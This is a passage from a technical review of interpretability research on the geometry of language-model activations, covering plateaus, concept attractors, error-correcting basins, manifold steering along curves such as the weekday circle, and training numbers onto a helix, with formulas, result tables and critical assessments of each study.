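where $F$ gives the activation after the last layer. One pair of prompts consisted of "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". The most likely next word is "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. In Qwen2-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, the output for pairs like this one stayed near that of the first prompt, jumped around the middle of the path, and then stayed near that of the second. The model's relative preference for the two next words followed much the same pattern.

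For prompts with similar meanings, such as those ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy different stable regions and similar prompts share one. The second conclusion is less secure because their curves show $d(\alpha)$ as a fraction of $d(1)$, so they don't show the size of the total change, and because models with random weights also produce nearly straight lines. In the larger Qwen2 models, the curves for similar and dissimilar prompts differed less. The researchers suggest that more capable models may distinguish even very similar prompts.

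The main experiment used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and five models: OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. In both families, the jumps were steeper in larger models. Depth may explain part of this, because OLMo-7B has twice as many layers as OLMo-1B, but it can't explain any difference between the two larger Qwen2 models, which both have 28 layers.

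The jumps also sharpened during training, but stopped sharpening earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. The researchers took flat slices through three real activations and coloured each point by how closely its output matched those of the three activations. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. As training went on, solid patches appeared, their edges sharpened, and some seemed to split. Steeper jumps on average could therefore reflect both sharper boundaries and more regions.

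The regions appear to be far larger than the pieces on which a network computes a single linear function, because a path that crossed one boundary between regions switched the signs of hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and they don't explain why. Since Gemma models work well, either a language model can work well without such regions or this test fails to detect them in Gemma.

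The path itself could cause part of a jump, but it can't account for much of it, because the untrained models had the same kind of path and no clear jump. Halfway along a straight line between two perpendicular activations of equal length, the vector is only 71% as long as at either end, and its direction changes twice as fast. Layers that rescale activations respond mainly to direction, so their output would change faster in the middle.

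*Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) removed most of this effect by following an arc that kept the activations from becoming unusually short. Plateaus still appeared in GPT-2 Large, and nearly identical ones appeared in a version of the model without the usual rescaling. With each layer, the plateaus became flatter and the boundaries between them sharper, much as a tanh function sharpens when it is applied repeatedly. When the arc was applied at a later layer, fewer layers remained to sharpen the boundaries, so the jumps were gentler.

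They then held the output of one type of component constant along the whole path. Freezing the attention outputs had little effect, but freezing the MLP outputs eliminated the plateaus. At the boundaries, the MLPs were unusually sensitive to changes in their input, which spread neighbouring activations apart and left most of them near one prompt or the other. So in GPT-2 Large, the MLPs do most of the work of sorting activations into regions. (Nishikawa and colleagues use the term "invariance region" for something different, a set of states whose output survives the suppression of attention.)

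These findings could hold even if the regions did not correspond to concepts. The experiments measure whether the final output stays the same, and prompts about different subjects can have the same next word. To show that error correction acts on particular concepts, researchers have to compare directions, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) have begun to do in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

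### Concept attractors as iterated function systems

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) found that activations for prompts about related subjects cluster at particular layers. The questions "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" share few words, but their activations are close together at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B. At that layer, 28 prompts about four fictional worlds formed four clusters. Prompts about programming languages clustered at layer 19, those about literature at layer 18 and those about natural languages at layer 27. In Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, clusters formed at other layers.

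For each family of concepts, the researchers chose the layer where the concepts' average activations were furthest apart relative to the spread around them. This choice makes the clusters look as distinct as possible, but it doesn't explain why they form.

Their explanation uses iterated function systems, the mathematics behind many fractals. A function is *contractive* if it always brings two points closer together by at least some fixed factor. An iterated function system applies several contractive functions to a set of points, combines the results, and repeats:

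$$\mathcal F(S) = f_1(S)\cup f_2(S)\cup\dots\cup f_N(S)$$

Whatever (bounded, closed) set one starts with, the repeated sets approach the same final set, which is the system's attractor. Chytas and Singh propose that a model's layers act like a collection of such systems, one for each concept. As a first approximation, they replace all the layers up to the cluster with repetitions of one function per concept:

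$$\phi(v) = Mv+t, \qquad \phi^k(v)-v^* = M^k(v-v^*)$$

The matrix $M$ shrinks every vector by at least some fixed factor, and $v^*$ is the only point that φ leaves in place. Each repetition brings $v$ closer to $v^*$, wherever $v$ started, as the second formula shows. The researchers choose $M$, $t$ and the number of repetitions so that φ carries a concept's activations from the bottom of the model to where they cluster.

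A good fit is easy to get, because for Llama-3.1-8B $M$ has almost 17 million entries. The theory itself also has a problem. A contractive function has exactly one attractor, so the function for Narnia would send *Star Wars* prompts to the Narnia point as well. The theory therefore needs a separate function for each concept, although all prompts pass through the same layers. To select the right function, the network must already have distinguished the concepts. A single function can have two attractors, as tanh(2*x*) does, but only if it pushes points apart at the boundary between them, and then it isn't contractive everywhere. The sharp jumps between stable regions are this kind of stretching. Contraction can therefore describe what happens inside a region, but not how the regions separate.

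Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, tested more directly whether the layers of Llama-3.1-8B pull activations back. They moved activations to distant points in a plane of principal components and followed them through the next several layers. Activations displaced in early layers moved back towards where they had started, while those displaced in later layers also moved systematically, but not back. This result, which the researchers call preliminary, gives little support to the idea of a steady pull that lasts until concepts cluster at layer 24.

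In practice, Chytas and Singh use a much simpler "attractor", the average activation of a concept's examples at the chosen layer. This is the centroid of the point view, and it contains recognisable information about the concept. When they converted the average for *The Lord of the Rings* into vocabulary scores, the highest-scoring tokens included "Tolkien" and "Auckland", a city in New Zealand, where the films were shot. But English had two separate attractors when they combined sentences from two datasets with different styles, so here too a concept's location depends on the examples.

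Chytas and Singh tested these averages on TOFU, a benchmark for making a model forget selected information. Its makers invented 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on them. Their method stores an average for each author the model should forget. If a new activation is similar enough to a stored average, the system prints a fixed message instead of the answer. The table shows how much the model's answers about these authors still overlapped with the correct ones, and how well it handled other questions. ECO, a rival method, needs both training and examples of what the model should remember.

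| Share of authors to forget | Overlap, original model | Overlap, Chytas and Singh | Overlap, ECO | Other questions, original | Other questions, Chytas and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.7 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| 5% | 97.7 | 10.3 | 7.6 | 62.7 | 61.2 |
| 10% | 97.7 | 19.5 | 6.9 | 62.7 | 61.3 |

The method takes little compute and works well for a few authors, but ECO does better on the longer lists. The method also leaves the information in the model, since it only filters the answers. In another experiment, subtracting the average activation for toxic text at layer 16 lowered a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7, although the rewritten sentences also matched the reference texts less closely. These applications measure similarity to a centroid or steer along a direction, so they would work equally well if the layers didn't pull activations towards anything.

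### Barriers between natural activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, measured how groups of layers stretch and compress the space around activations. They suspected that the layers themselves keep a model coherent when someone disturbs it. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and used Llama 3 8B Instruct for one case study.

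Their probe is a circle around the origin that passes through an activation $x$:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \|x\|\,(\hat x\cos\theta+u\sin\theta)$$

Here $\hat x$ is the direction of $x$, and $u$ is a unit vector at right angles to it. Every point on the circle is as long as $x$, so the test changes only the direction. The researchers sent the whole circle through a few layers $f$ and calculated its speed on the other side:

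$$\text{speed}(\theta) = \left\|\frac{d}{d\theta}f(\gamma(\theta))\right\|$$

A low speed means neighbouring activations end up closer together than neighbours elsewhere on the circle. At a peak in speed, the layers spread neighbouring activations apart. A basin here is a stretch of low speed between two peaks. The measure is relative, so activations inside a basin may still move apart slightly. In some experiments, the researchers removed all the preceding text except the marker that opens the sequence, to isolate the MLPs.

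They compared natural activations, from web pages and other documents, with two kinds of imitation. *Gaussian* imitations have the same average and covariances as natural activations. *Shuffled* imitations take each coordinate from a randomly chosen natural activation. Both kinds also sat in their own low-speed basins, so having a basin did not distinguish natural activations from imitations. This seems to conflict with the earlier work on GPT-2, in which random activations had no plateau. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, also found no plateaus around activations assembled from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. But those studies used a different model and a longer stretch of its layers, so the results may be compatible.

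The difference appeared when Finlayson and colleagues drew a circle through *two* activations. Between two natural activations, the speed rose to a peak, which the researchers call a barrier. Two imitations usually lay in the same basin, with no barrier between them. In a test on 128 new pairs, barrier height separated natural pairs from imitation pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model and the type of imitation. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen natural pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen imitation pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

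The Gaussian imitations have the same averages and covariances as the real activations. PCA uses only these statistics, so it would find the same directions in both sets, with the same amount of variation along each. The layers still respond to the two sets differently, so describing activations only by flat subspaces and their variances leaves out something that affects the computation. The barriers do not by themselves show that each concept has a basin, because the researchers chose the pairs at random from different texts. They expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those for one token in slightly different contexts, which may lie on a low-dimensional manifold.

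They also cite the length of the activations as evidence of error correction. Natural activations usually grow longer at a moderate rate from layer to layer. Many of the imitations shrank at first, then approached the natural growth rate as they passed through more layers. Shrinking is unusual because the layers must add vectors that point against the activation, which rarely happens by chance in thousands of dimensions. However, a return to normal growth shows only that the model has brought an activation back to typical behaviour, not that it has recovered any particular meaning.

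### Steering into a basin

The same probe can test for basins along a concept's direction. Finlayson and colleagues took the average difference between Llama 3 8B Instruct's activations on harmful and harmless requests, and examined the model's responses along that direction. They found two basins at many positions in a response. The activations lay in one basin when the model answered "Why is the sky blue?" and in the other when it refused to answer "How do I poison someone?"

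They then moved only the activation for the first token of the sky answer into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the activations for later tokens tended to lie in the refusal basin too. This is less intrusive than the usual method of steering at every position. But the later activations aren't necessarily evidence of a lasting pull, because the response already began like a refusal and those words were part of the model's input.

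For languages, the researchers averaged the layer 16 activations of English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles. They subtracted the English average from the other two to get one direction from English to Chinese and another from English to Greek. On the surface defined by these directions, each language had its own basin in every sample they show. The English basin was by far the largest, and the barriers between basins met in a T shape, with Chinese and Greek sharing the remaining area. This fits the dominance of English in the training data, and the researchers suggest that the model may treat English as a category apart from the other two.

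If steering works by carrying an activation from one basin to another, a push of fixed strength will be too weak for some tokens and too strong for others. Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose the strength separately for each token. They traced the speed along the English–Chinese direction and moved the activation to the bottom of the deepest other basin within a maximum distance. If the only other basin lay in the opposite direction, the output was often already Chinese, so they left the activation unchanged. In fewer than 0.5% of cases there was no second basin, and they used a fixed strength.

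They compared this with a fixed strength they had tuned on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia, and with an "oracle" that tried many strengths and picked the best for each token. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's most likely next token was Chinese. Each test used 10,000 tokens.

| Steering strength | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference between the averages | 59.2% | 58.6% |
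| Tuned fixed strength | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Chosen per token to land in a basin | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 82.4% |

The basin method closed about 40% of the gap between the tuned strength and the oracle on web text unlike the tuning data, but only about 10% on Wikipedia. The advantage on unfamiliar text makes sense if the basins contain information that a single tuned strength can't capture. Even the oracle fell well short of 100%, mainly because some tokens were fragments of English words that the model would complete in English at any strength.

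The experiment provides modest evidence that basins matter to the output. Apart from the oracle, the competing methods used the same strength for every token, so some of the gain might come simply from varying the strength between tokens. A rule that turned every activation by the same angle would be a useful comparison. The test also checks only the script of the next token, not whether the Chinese text makes sense.

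### Attractor states in conversations

AI researchers also use "attractor" for a state that conversations between models tend to reach, which has little to do with the shape of a concept. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in conversations between copies of the model. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, summarise the finding that in more than 90% of these conversations, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. *Models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a forum post, reports different patterns in other models. For example, two copies of GPT-5.2 tended to start designing systems and procedures, while OLMo had no clear pattern.

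Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, then used a separate small network to compute text embeddings of the replies. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last replies fell into a region of the embedding space that differed from model to model. When two different models debated, their replies moved towards each other, but not equally, as Claude Haiku drew its partners strongly towards its own style and moved little itself. Ko and Geiping did not examine the debating models' activations.

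In such a conversation, the whole model runs repeatedly, reading a growing text and adding to it. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) applies the same idea to a single answer, treating correct and hallucinated continuations as two basins that a model can enter as it writes. In both cases the state moves from token to token or from turn to turn, whereas a concept's basin concerns how the layers change one activation while the model processes one token. A model could therefore drift into the same kind of conversation every time without having any basins among its layers, or the reverse.

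## Whether curvature matters to what the network does

A curve can be visible in a network's activations without affecting its output, as may be the case for the weekday circle in GPT-2. To test whether a curve matters, researchers have to move an activation off it while staying inside the flat subspace that contains it. If only the subspace matters, a straight path between two days should work as well as a path around the circle.

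### A short cut through the circle

Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are three-sevenths of a turn apart, or about 154 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line between them lies at a distance of

$$\left\|\tfrac12\left(c_{\text{Monday}}+c_{\text{Thursday}}\right)\right\| = \cos\frac{154.3^\circ}{2} \approx 0.22$$

from the centre, where no natural activation sits. Its nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are 0.81 away and its furthest, Saturday, is 1.22 away, so it doesn't clearly belong to any day. The halfway point *around* the circle is only 0.45 from Tuesday and Wednesday.

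For short moves the two paths hardly differ: the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre.

### Steering along the curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* compares the two kinds of path in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They recorded the layer 28 activation at the last token of each question and averaged over all questions with the same correct answer, so the points on their weekday circle represent answers, not the days named in the questions. After reducing the activations to 64 principal components, they fitted a spline, a smooth curve that passes through every average. They closed the curve for weekdays and months and left it open for letters and ages.

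They built a second curve from the model's outputs. For weekdays, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. When the answer was Friday, the model gave most of the probability to Friday and much of the rest to neighbouring days, so the average outputs also formed a loop in calendar order. The researchers measured the distance between two outputs $p$ and $q$ with the Hellinger distance,

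$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\|\sqrt p-\sqrt q\,\big\|$$

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no overlap. Distances along the activation curve were almost proportional to distances along the output curve. Straight-line distances between activations matched the output curve less well, especially for months and ages.

For the steering test, they inserted 50 points from each path into a fixed set of 16 prompts. The two paths from concept value $a$ to concept value $b$ were

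$$\text{straight: } (1-t)\,c_a+t\,c_b, \qquad \text{curved: } s\big((1-t)\,u_a+t\,u_b\big)$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1, $u$ is a position along the spline and $s$ turns that position into an activation. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the probability passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight paths it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle some unrelated tokens became more likely than any single day.

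The researchers scored each path by how far its outputs strayed from the output curve, summing $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$ over the path, where $p$ is an output and $q$ is the nearest point on the curve. Straight paths strayed about 2.8 times as far on average. The last two columns of the table are from a reverse test, in which the researchers searched for activations that produce natural outputs.

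| Task | Match with output distances, along curve | Match, straight line | Deviation from natural outputs, along curve | Deviation, straight line | Fit to the curve (R²), path found from outputs | Fit (R²), straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
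| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The researchers also found a second coordinate in the 70-billion-parameter version of the model. The model's predictions were less certain when it added more days, and averages grouped by the size of the addition formed a series of circles arranged roughly in a cylinder. Steering around one circle still moved through the days in order, and the outputs were more spread out on the circles for larger additions.

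The deviation score is partly circular, because the researchers fitted the output curve only to questions with one right answer. An even split between Monday and Thursday therefore counts as unnatural, even though it would be a sensible output for a meeting that might fall on either day. (If every natural output put all its probability on one day, the split would score $-\log\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.35.) Besides following different paths, the two methods also changed different amounts of each prompt's activation. The researchers changed 64 components and kept the rest on the curved path, but replaced the whole activation on the straight path.

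Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, removed that second difference by confining both paths to 64 components in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The curve's advantage almost vanished: on their scale, the deviation for weekdays was 0.1011 along the curve and 0.1014 along the straight line. For months and ages, the straight line was slightly better. This is a weak test, though, because neither path steered well, and a path that barely changes the output has little chance to make it less natural. At the end of a path, the intended weekday was the model's top answer for only 29% of pairs, and its average probability was 5%.

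The steady passage from Monday to Tuesday may also be specific to late layers. The researchers picked layer 28 so that the model would have finished computing the answer, but Gupta and colleagues saw smooth responses at that layer and jumps when they intervened at layer 2.

### From outputs back to activations

The reverse test is stronger evidence. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* took 20 points along the output curve and searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search started from a straight line, and its objective contained no information about the activation curve. The resulting path still bent towards that curve, with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays, against 0.42 for a straight line. For ages the R² was only 0.47, so the curve left about half of the variation in the path unexplained. The comparison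 also ignores any movement outside the directions the curve uses, which makes the fit look better than it is.

They call the result a pullback, a term from geometry. The idea is to measure length in activation space with a rule $G$ that can vary from place to place. A short step $\Delta x$ from the point $x$ has the length

$$\sqrt{\Delta x^\top\, G(x)\,\Delta x}$$

and the length of a path is the sum of its steps. If $G$ is the identity matrix, this is ordinary length and the shortest path is a straight line. If $G$ makes movement cheap where natural activations are common and expensive elsewhere, the shortest path follows the activation curve. For the pullback,

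$$G = J^\top J+\epsilon I$$

where $J$ contains the slopes of the remaining layers, from the activation to the square roots of the output probabilities, and the small term $\epsilon I$ keeps every direction from being entirely free. Length then measures how much the *output* changes. A stretch of the curve across which the output stays the same has almost no length, so the pullback can describe a network with plateaus as well as one that treats the circle as a smooth scale.

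Oozeer and colleagues object that fitting a spline requires labelled averages and a decision in advance about whether the curve closes. Their method, which needs neither, trains a small network on pairs of activations so that the distance between its outputs for each pair matches the difference between the model's outputs. It then follows the shortest path as measured by that distance. This cut the deviation for weekdays to 0.0085, less than a tenth of the deviation with either the spline or the straight line, and cut the deviation for months by more than half. It did worse than both the spline and the straight line for letters and ages.

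For ages, the method ended with an average probability of 0.79 on the intended age, compared with 0.14 for the other two methods, but its paths passed through only 14% of the ages in between, compared with 95% for the spline. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the method's stronger effect comes from replacing the whole activation instead of 64 components. Even so, one can evidently control the answer without following the curve.

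### A grid that exists only in the prompt

Weekdays have a familiar order, which the model could have learned from text. In 2025, Core Francisco Park and colleagues devised a task using words with no familiar arrangement. They placed unrelated words such as "film" and "rain" on the points of a grid and wrote prompts by moving at random from each word to a neighbouring one. When the prompt is long enough, the model's activations for the words form the same grid, and the model learns to predict a neighbour of the current word.

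The manifold steering researchers repeated this in Llama-3.1-8B with a 5 × 5 grid, a 9 × 9 cylinder and random walks of 2,048 words. They fitted one curved sheet to the activations and another to the outputs. Distances along the two sheets had a correlation of 0.99 for both shapes. With straight-line distances, the correlation was 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. The grid's activation sheet was roughly half a sphere, because a random walk visits the inner points more often than the edges.

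Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the predictions up or down the grid with little sideways movement, and steering along the other moved them sideways with little vertical movement. Steering along straight paths again made the predictions jump from one end to the other. The words' positions are given only in the prompt, so the shape can't come from the statistics of the training text. But the researchers used the true grid positions to fit the sheets, so the test shows that a model can respond separately to two coordinates that are already known and doesn't provide a way to find them.

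The advantage of curved over straight-line distances was largest in the small model that predicts images of a car on a hill. Distances along its activation curve had a correlation of 0.996 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The curve folds back on itself, so the activation for the car at the left-hand wall lies close to the one for the car at its goal. The garbled images from the straight path are stronger evidence than the 0.996 correlation, which means little here because the researchers defined the output in this case by the activation's distances from points on the curve.

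### Beliefs about a bell curve

*The Shape of Beliefs* studies quantities that a model must infer from its prompt. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution. Its activations traced a curve as the mean went from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation (the spread) held at 100. They traced a second curve, roughly perpendicular to the first, as the spread went from 20 to 200 with the mean held at 500. Other Llama models and models from the OLMo and LFM families showed similar curves.

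The task doesn't force the mean onto a curve. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log probability of the number $n$ is

$$\log p(n) = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,n-\frac{n^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every number, so it cancels when the model turns scores into probabilities. With σ fixed, raising the mean therefore adds a multiple of $n$ to each number's score. Each score is a weighted sum of the final activation's entries, so moving the activation along a straight line could in principle shift the mean without changing the spread. The model doesn't appear to do this. One possible reason is that it rescales the final activation to a standard length before computing the scores, and activations of equal length can't all lie on one line.

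When the researchers moved activations in a straight line from the average activation for a mean of 300 towards the average for 700, the output distribution reached a mean of 500 but became much too wide. Steering along the curve moved the mean and kept the spread close to 100. Steering along the difference between the linear probes for 300 and 700 also widened the distribution, but steering in a direction that changed gradually from probe to probe preserved the spread for means between 300 and about 500.

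The probes show how a concept can be linearly readable without having a single direction. A linear classifier could tell nine means apart with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 did worse the further along the curve it was tested, because the direction that separates neighbouring means changes along the curve.

An independent researcher has since reproduced the curves and the difference between the two kinds of steering in the same model. Probes for intermediate means, however, were harder to predict from their neighbours than the original figures suggest, even with the original code. The original work also reports that the set of probes needs fewer dimensions at the last layer, but this drop disappeared when the researcher trained the probes with a different optimiser.

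The model doesn't always follow the curve for a fixed spread. When the researchers switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's mean adjusted quickly, but its distribution first widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. A wide distribution is therefore normal for a model that has just seen surprising numbers. The problem with straight steering is that it changes the spread when the aim is to change only the mean.

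### Training numbers onto a helix

All of these experiments intervene in models that have already learned their task. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, imposed a curve during training and measured whether the model learned faster. They trained models on web text mixed with addition problems, using numbers up to 999, and added a term to the training objective:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{text}}+\lambda\big(1-\text{CKA}(H,F)\big), \qquad \text{CKA}(H,F)=\frac{\langle K_H,K_F\rangle}{\|K_H\|\,\|K_F\|}$$

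$H$ contains the activations for the numbers, and $F$ contains their positions on a helix similar to the one Kantamneni and Tegmark found, but with an extra circle of period 1,000. $K_H$ is a table of the inner products between the numbers' activations, and $K_F$ is the same table for their helix positions, both after subtracting the average. CKA equals 1 when the activations have the same shape as the helix, whatever their size and orientation. The extra term was active from 5% to 40% of the way through training.

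When addition problems made up 2% of the text, a model with 53 million parameters solved 18% of held-out problems without the helix and 70% with it, averaged over the course of training. The figures were 29% and 79% for 190 million parameters, and 24% and 77% for 505 million. In the smallest model, a helix with the numbers in shuffled order gave no gain, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having an extra training signal.

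The effect of model size depends on whether the amount of training text is fixed or grows with the model. Hong and colleagues trained models of nine sizes, from 53 million to 1.07 billion parameters, on the same 300 million tokens, 7% of them arithmetic. The helix added between 23 and 36 percentage points at every size. The gain tended to grow with size, but only because larger models without the helix did worse on so little text, while those with it stayed at 89–90%. The statistical evidence for this trend was not very strong. When larger models received proportionally more text, there was no consistent trend, and in one series the gain fell from 64 points at 190 million parameters to 13 at 1.07 billion. Longer training also reduces the gain. With 2% arithmetic, training the smallest model on four times as much text cut its gain from about 52 points to 16.5.

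In these small models, much of the helix's benefit seems to come from place value rather than curvature. The models treat every number up to 999 as a single token, so they have to learn that 47 means four tens and seven units. Splitting numbers into digits made learning about as fast as the best helix did, and adding the helix then helped little. For two-digit numbers, a target that encoded only the units and tens gave 75–85% of the helix's gain. But when Hong and colleagues fine-tuned partly trained OLMo-2 models, a target with a separate direction for each digit, and so no curve, gave only about a third of the helix's gain.

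The best evidence that the helix's shape itself matters comes from multiplication. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B on addition, subtraction and multiplication together, starting from early checkpoints. The helix raised accuracy on addition and subtraction by 12 to 21 points but lowered it on multiplication by 11 to 12. Adding 3 turns each circle of the helix by the same angle whatever the starting number, but when multiplying by 3, the angle depends on the starting number. If the helix only made numbers easier to tell apart, it should have helped with all three operations.

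The models also use the coordinates they are given. In one experiment, the numbers from 700 to 999 appeared in web text but never in an addition problem, and models without the helix added them correctly at most about 11% of the time. Placing the numbers' embeddings on the helix throughout training raised this to 99%. When the researchers then gave a number the coordinates of a different one, the model usually gave the answer for that other number. But moving a trained model's activations onto a perfect helix, without further training, never improved its arithmetic. The helix helps a model learn addition, but small deviations from it in a trained model seem to do little harm.

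### When a straight line is enough

Defenders of the flat view can point out that researchers chose nearly all of these tasks because the values have a known cycle, order or grid. In the language tasks, the values are also the answers, so the output displays the concept's structure directly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* acknowledges that it is not yet known whether refusal or sycophancy has a comparable geometry. Hong and colleagues tested hand-made shapes for 36 kinds of concept in fine-tuning. Among the shapes that didn't already encode the answers, only those for numbers and months gave robust gains. Better shapes might have helped with the other concepts, but curvature does not reliably improve learning.

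The two steering paths also end at the same point. Someone who wants to change Monday to Thursday can insert the average activation for Thursday and skip everything in between. The path matters only if someone wants an intermediate value or if the push is too weak and stops partway. A concept with two values, such as formal or informal, may have no meaningful intermediate values, and two averages always lie on a straight line.

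Yet steering often fails for two-valued concepts as well. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each steering vector $v$ was the average difference between the activations for answers that show the behaviour and answers that don't:

$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\delta_i,\qquad \delta_i=x_i^{+}-x_i^{-}$$

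Steering was more reliable when the individual differences $\delta_i$ pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations were well separated along $v$.

The weekday circle shows how curvature can make the differences between concepts disagree. Suppose we want a vector that means "one day later". Each step from one day to the next is turned by about 51 degrees from the step before it. The seven steps add up to zero, so their average is zero and adding it changes nothing, although a rotation by about 51 degrees would move every day forward by one. By contrast, if changing English to French adds nearly the same vector to every text, the differences agree and adding that vector should work.

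Braun concludes that steering vectors are unreliable when a straight direction approximates the behaviour's representation poorly. This is plausible, but the activation differences could also point in different directions without any curvature, if the questions in a set tested several unrelated behaviours or if the details of each question affected the activations more than the behaviour did. Braun also found that different styles of training prompt gave vectors that pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well, so a vector that steers successfully isn't necessarily the only direction for the concept.

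Both measurements need only the activations already collected to build the vector, so they are easy to run first. There is little reason to fit a curve unless the results are poor. In that case, curvature is one possible explanation to test. Besides fitting a curve, another possible remedy is to choose the steering strength separately for each token, as basin-aware steering does.

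## Whether transformers have attractors in the strict sense

To steer into a basin, one only needs later layers to treat a region of activations in much the same way. An attractor requires more. Take one function $F$ that sends each state to another state in the same space, and write $F^n$ for applying it $n$ times. A set $A$ is an attractor if

$$F(A)=A \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{distance}\big(F^n(x),\,A\big)\to 0\ \text{ as } n\to\infty$$

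for every starting state $x$ close enough to $A$. (Most definitions add that states starting near $A$ must stay near it on the way.) The strict basin of $A$ contains all the states that eventually approach it, such as the positive numbers for the attractor of tanh(2*x*) near 0.96. Attractors can also be loops or more complicated sets.

### Where the layers fall short

In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights. Suppose one layer replaces $x$ with $x/2$ and the next replaces it with $(x+1)/2$. Each layer halves the distance between any two states, so states that start 1 apart are ¼ apart after both. But the first layer leaves only 0 unchanged and the second leaves only 1 unchanged, so no state is unchanged by both. If the two layers alternated forever, the state would approach a cycle between ⅓ and ⅔. Without repetition, we can say only that the two states moved closer.

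Transformers also have a finite number of layers, whereas an attractor is defined by what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity. A function that shrinks all distances by 2% has an attractor, but after 32 applications, one for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a point would still be 52% of its original distance from it.

The activation at one position is not a complete state. Attention brings in information from other positions at every layer, so the same activation for "Monday" can lead to different activations in later layers, depending on the sentence. Nishikawa and colleagues treat the activations for the whole text as a single state. An attractor would then be a set of activations for entire texts rather than for the word "Monday".

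Nishikawa and colleagues therefore replace the strict definition with a test of the output. Let $p$ be the model's usual next-token probabilities, and let $p_k$ be the probabilities when one switches off attention's contributions from layer $k$ onward. The state has reached an invariance region if

$$D(p,\,p_k)\le\varepsilon$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities and ε is a chosen tolerance. The critical depth is the earliest layer from which this holds for every later $k$ as well.

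They tried this on the 24-layer Pythia-410M with two prompts. Switching attention off from a later layer onward generally changed the predictions after "recognition" and "symbolic" less, and the two curves had different shapes. They did not fix a value for ε, so they report no critical depths. The trend is also weak evidence of a basin, because switching attention off later removes fewer contributions and should do less damage whether or not there is a basin. Switching off the MLPs did much more harm. When done from early layers, it pushed the model's original top prediction down the ranking by several orders of magnitude. The MLPs evidently affect the predicted word more than attention does in this model, but that doesn't show that they pull states together.

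### Attention with the same weights in every layer

Strict attraction becomes provable if every layer is the same. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens of a text as particles on a sphere and the layers as continuous time. The sphere stands for the rescaling that keeps activations at a fixed length. They leave out the MLPs. In the simplest version, they also set three matrices to the identity: the query and key matrices, which determine how much one token attends to another, and the value matrix, which determines what it receives. Token $i$ then moves according to

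$$\dot x_i = P_i\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j\Big), \qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_k}}$$

where $P_i$ removes the part of the movement that would take the token off the sphere, and a larger β makes attention favour similar tokens more strongly.

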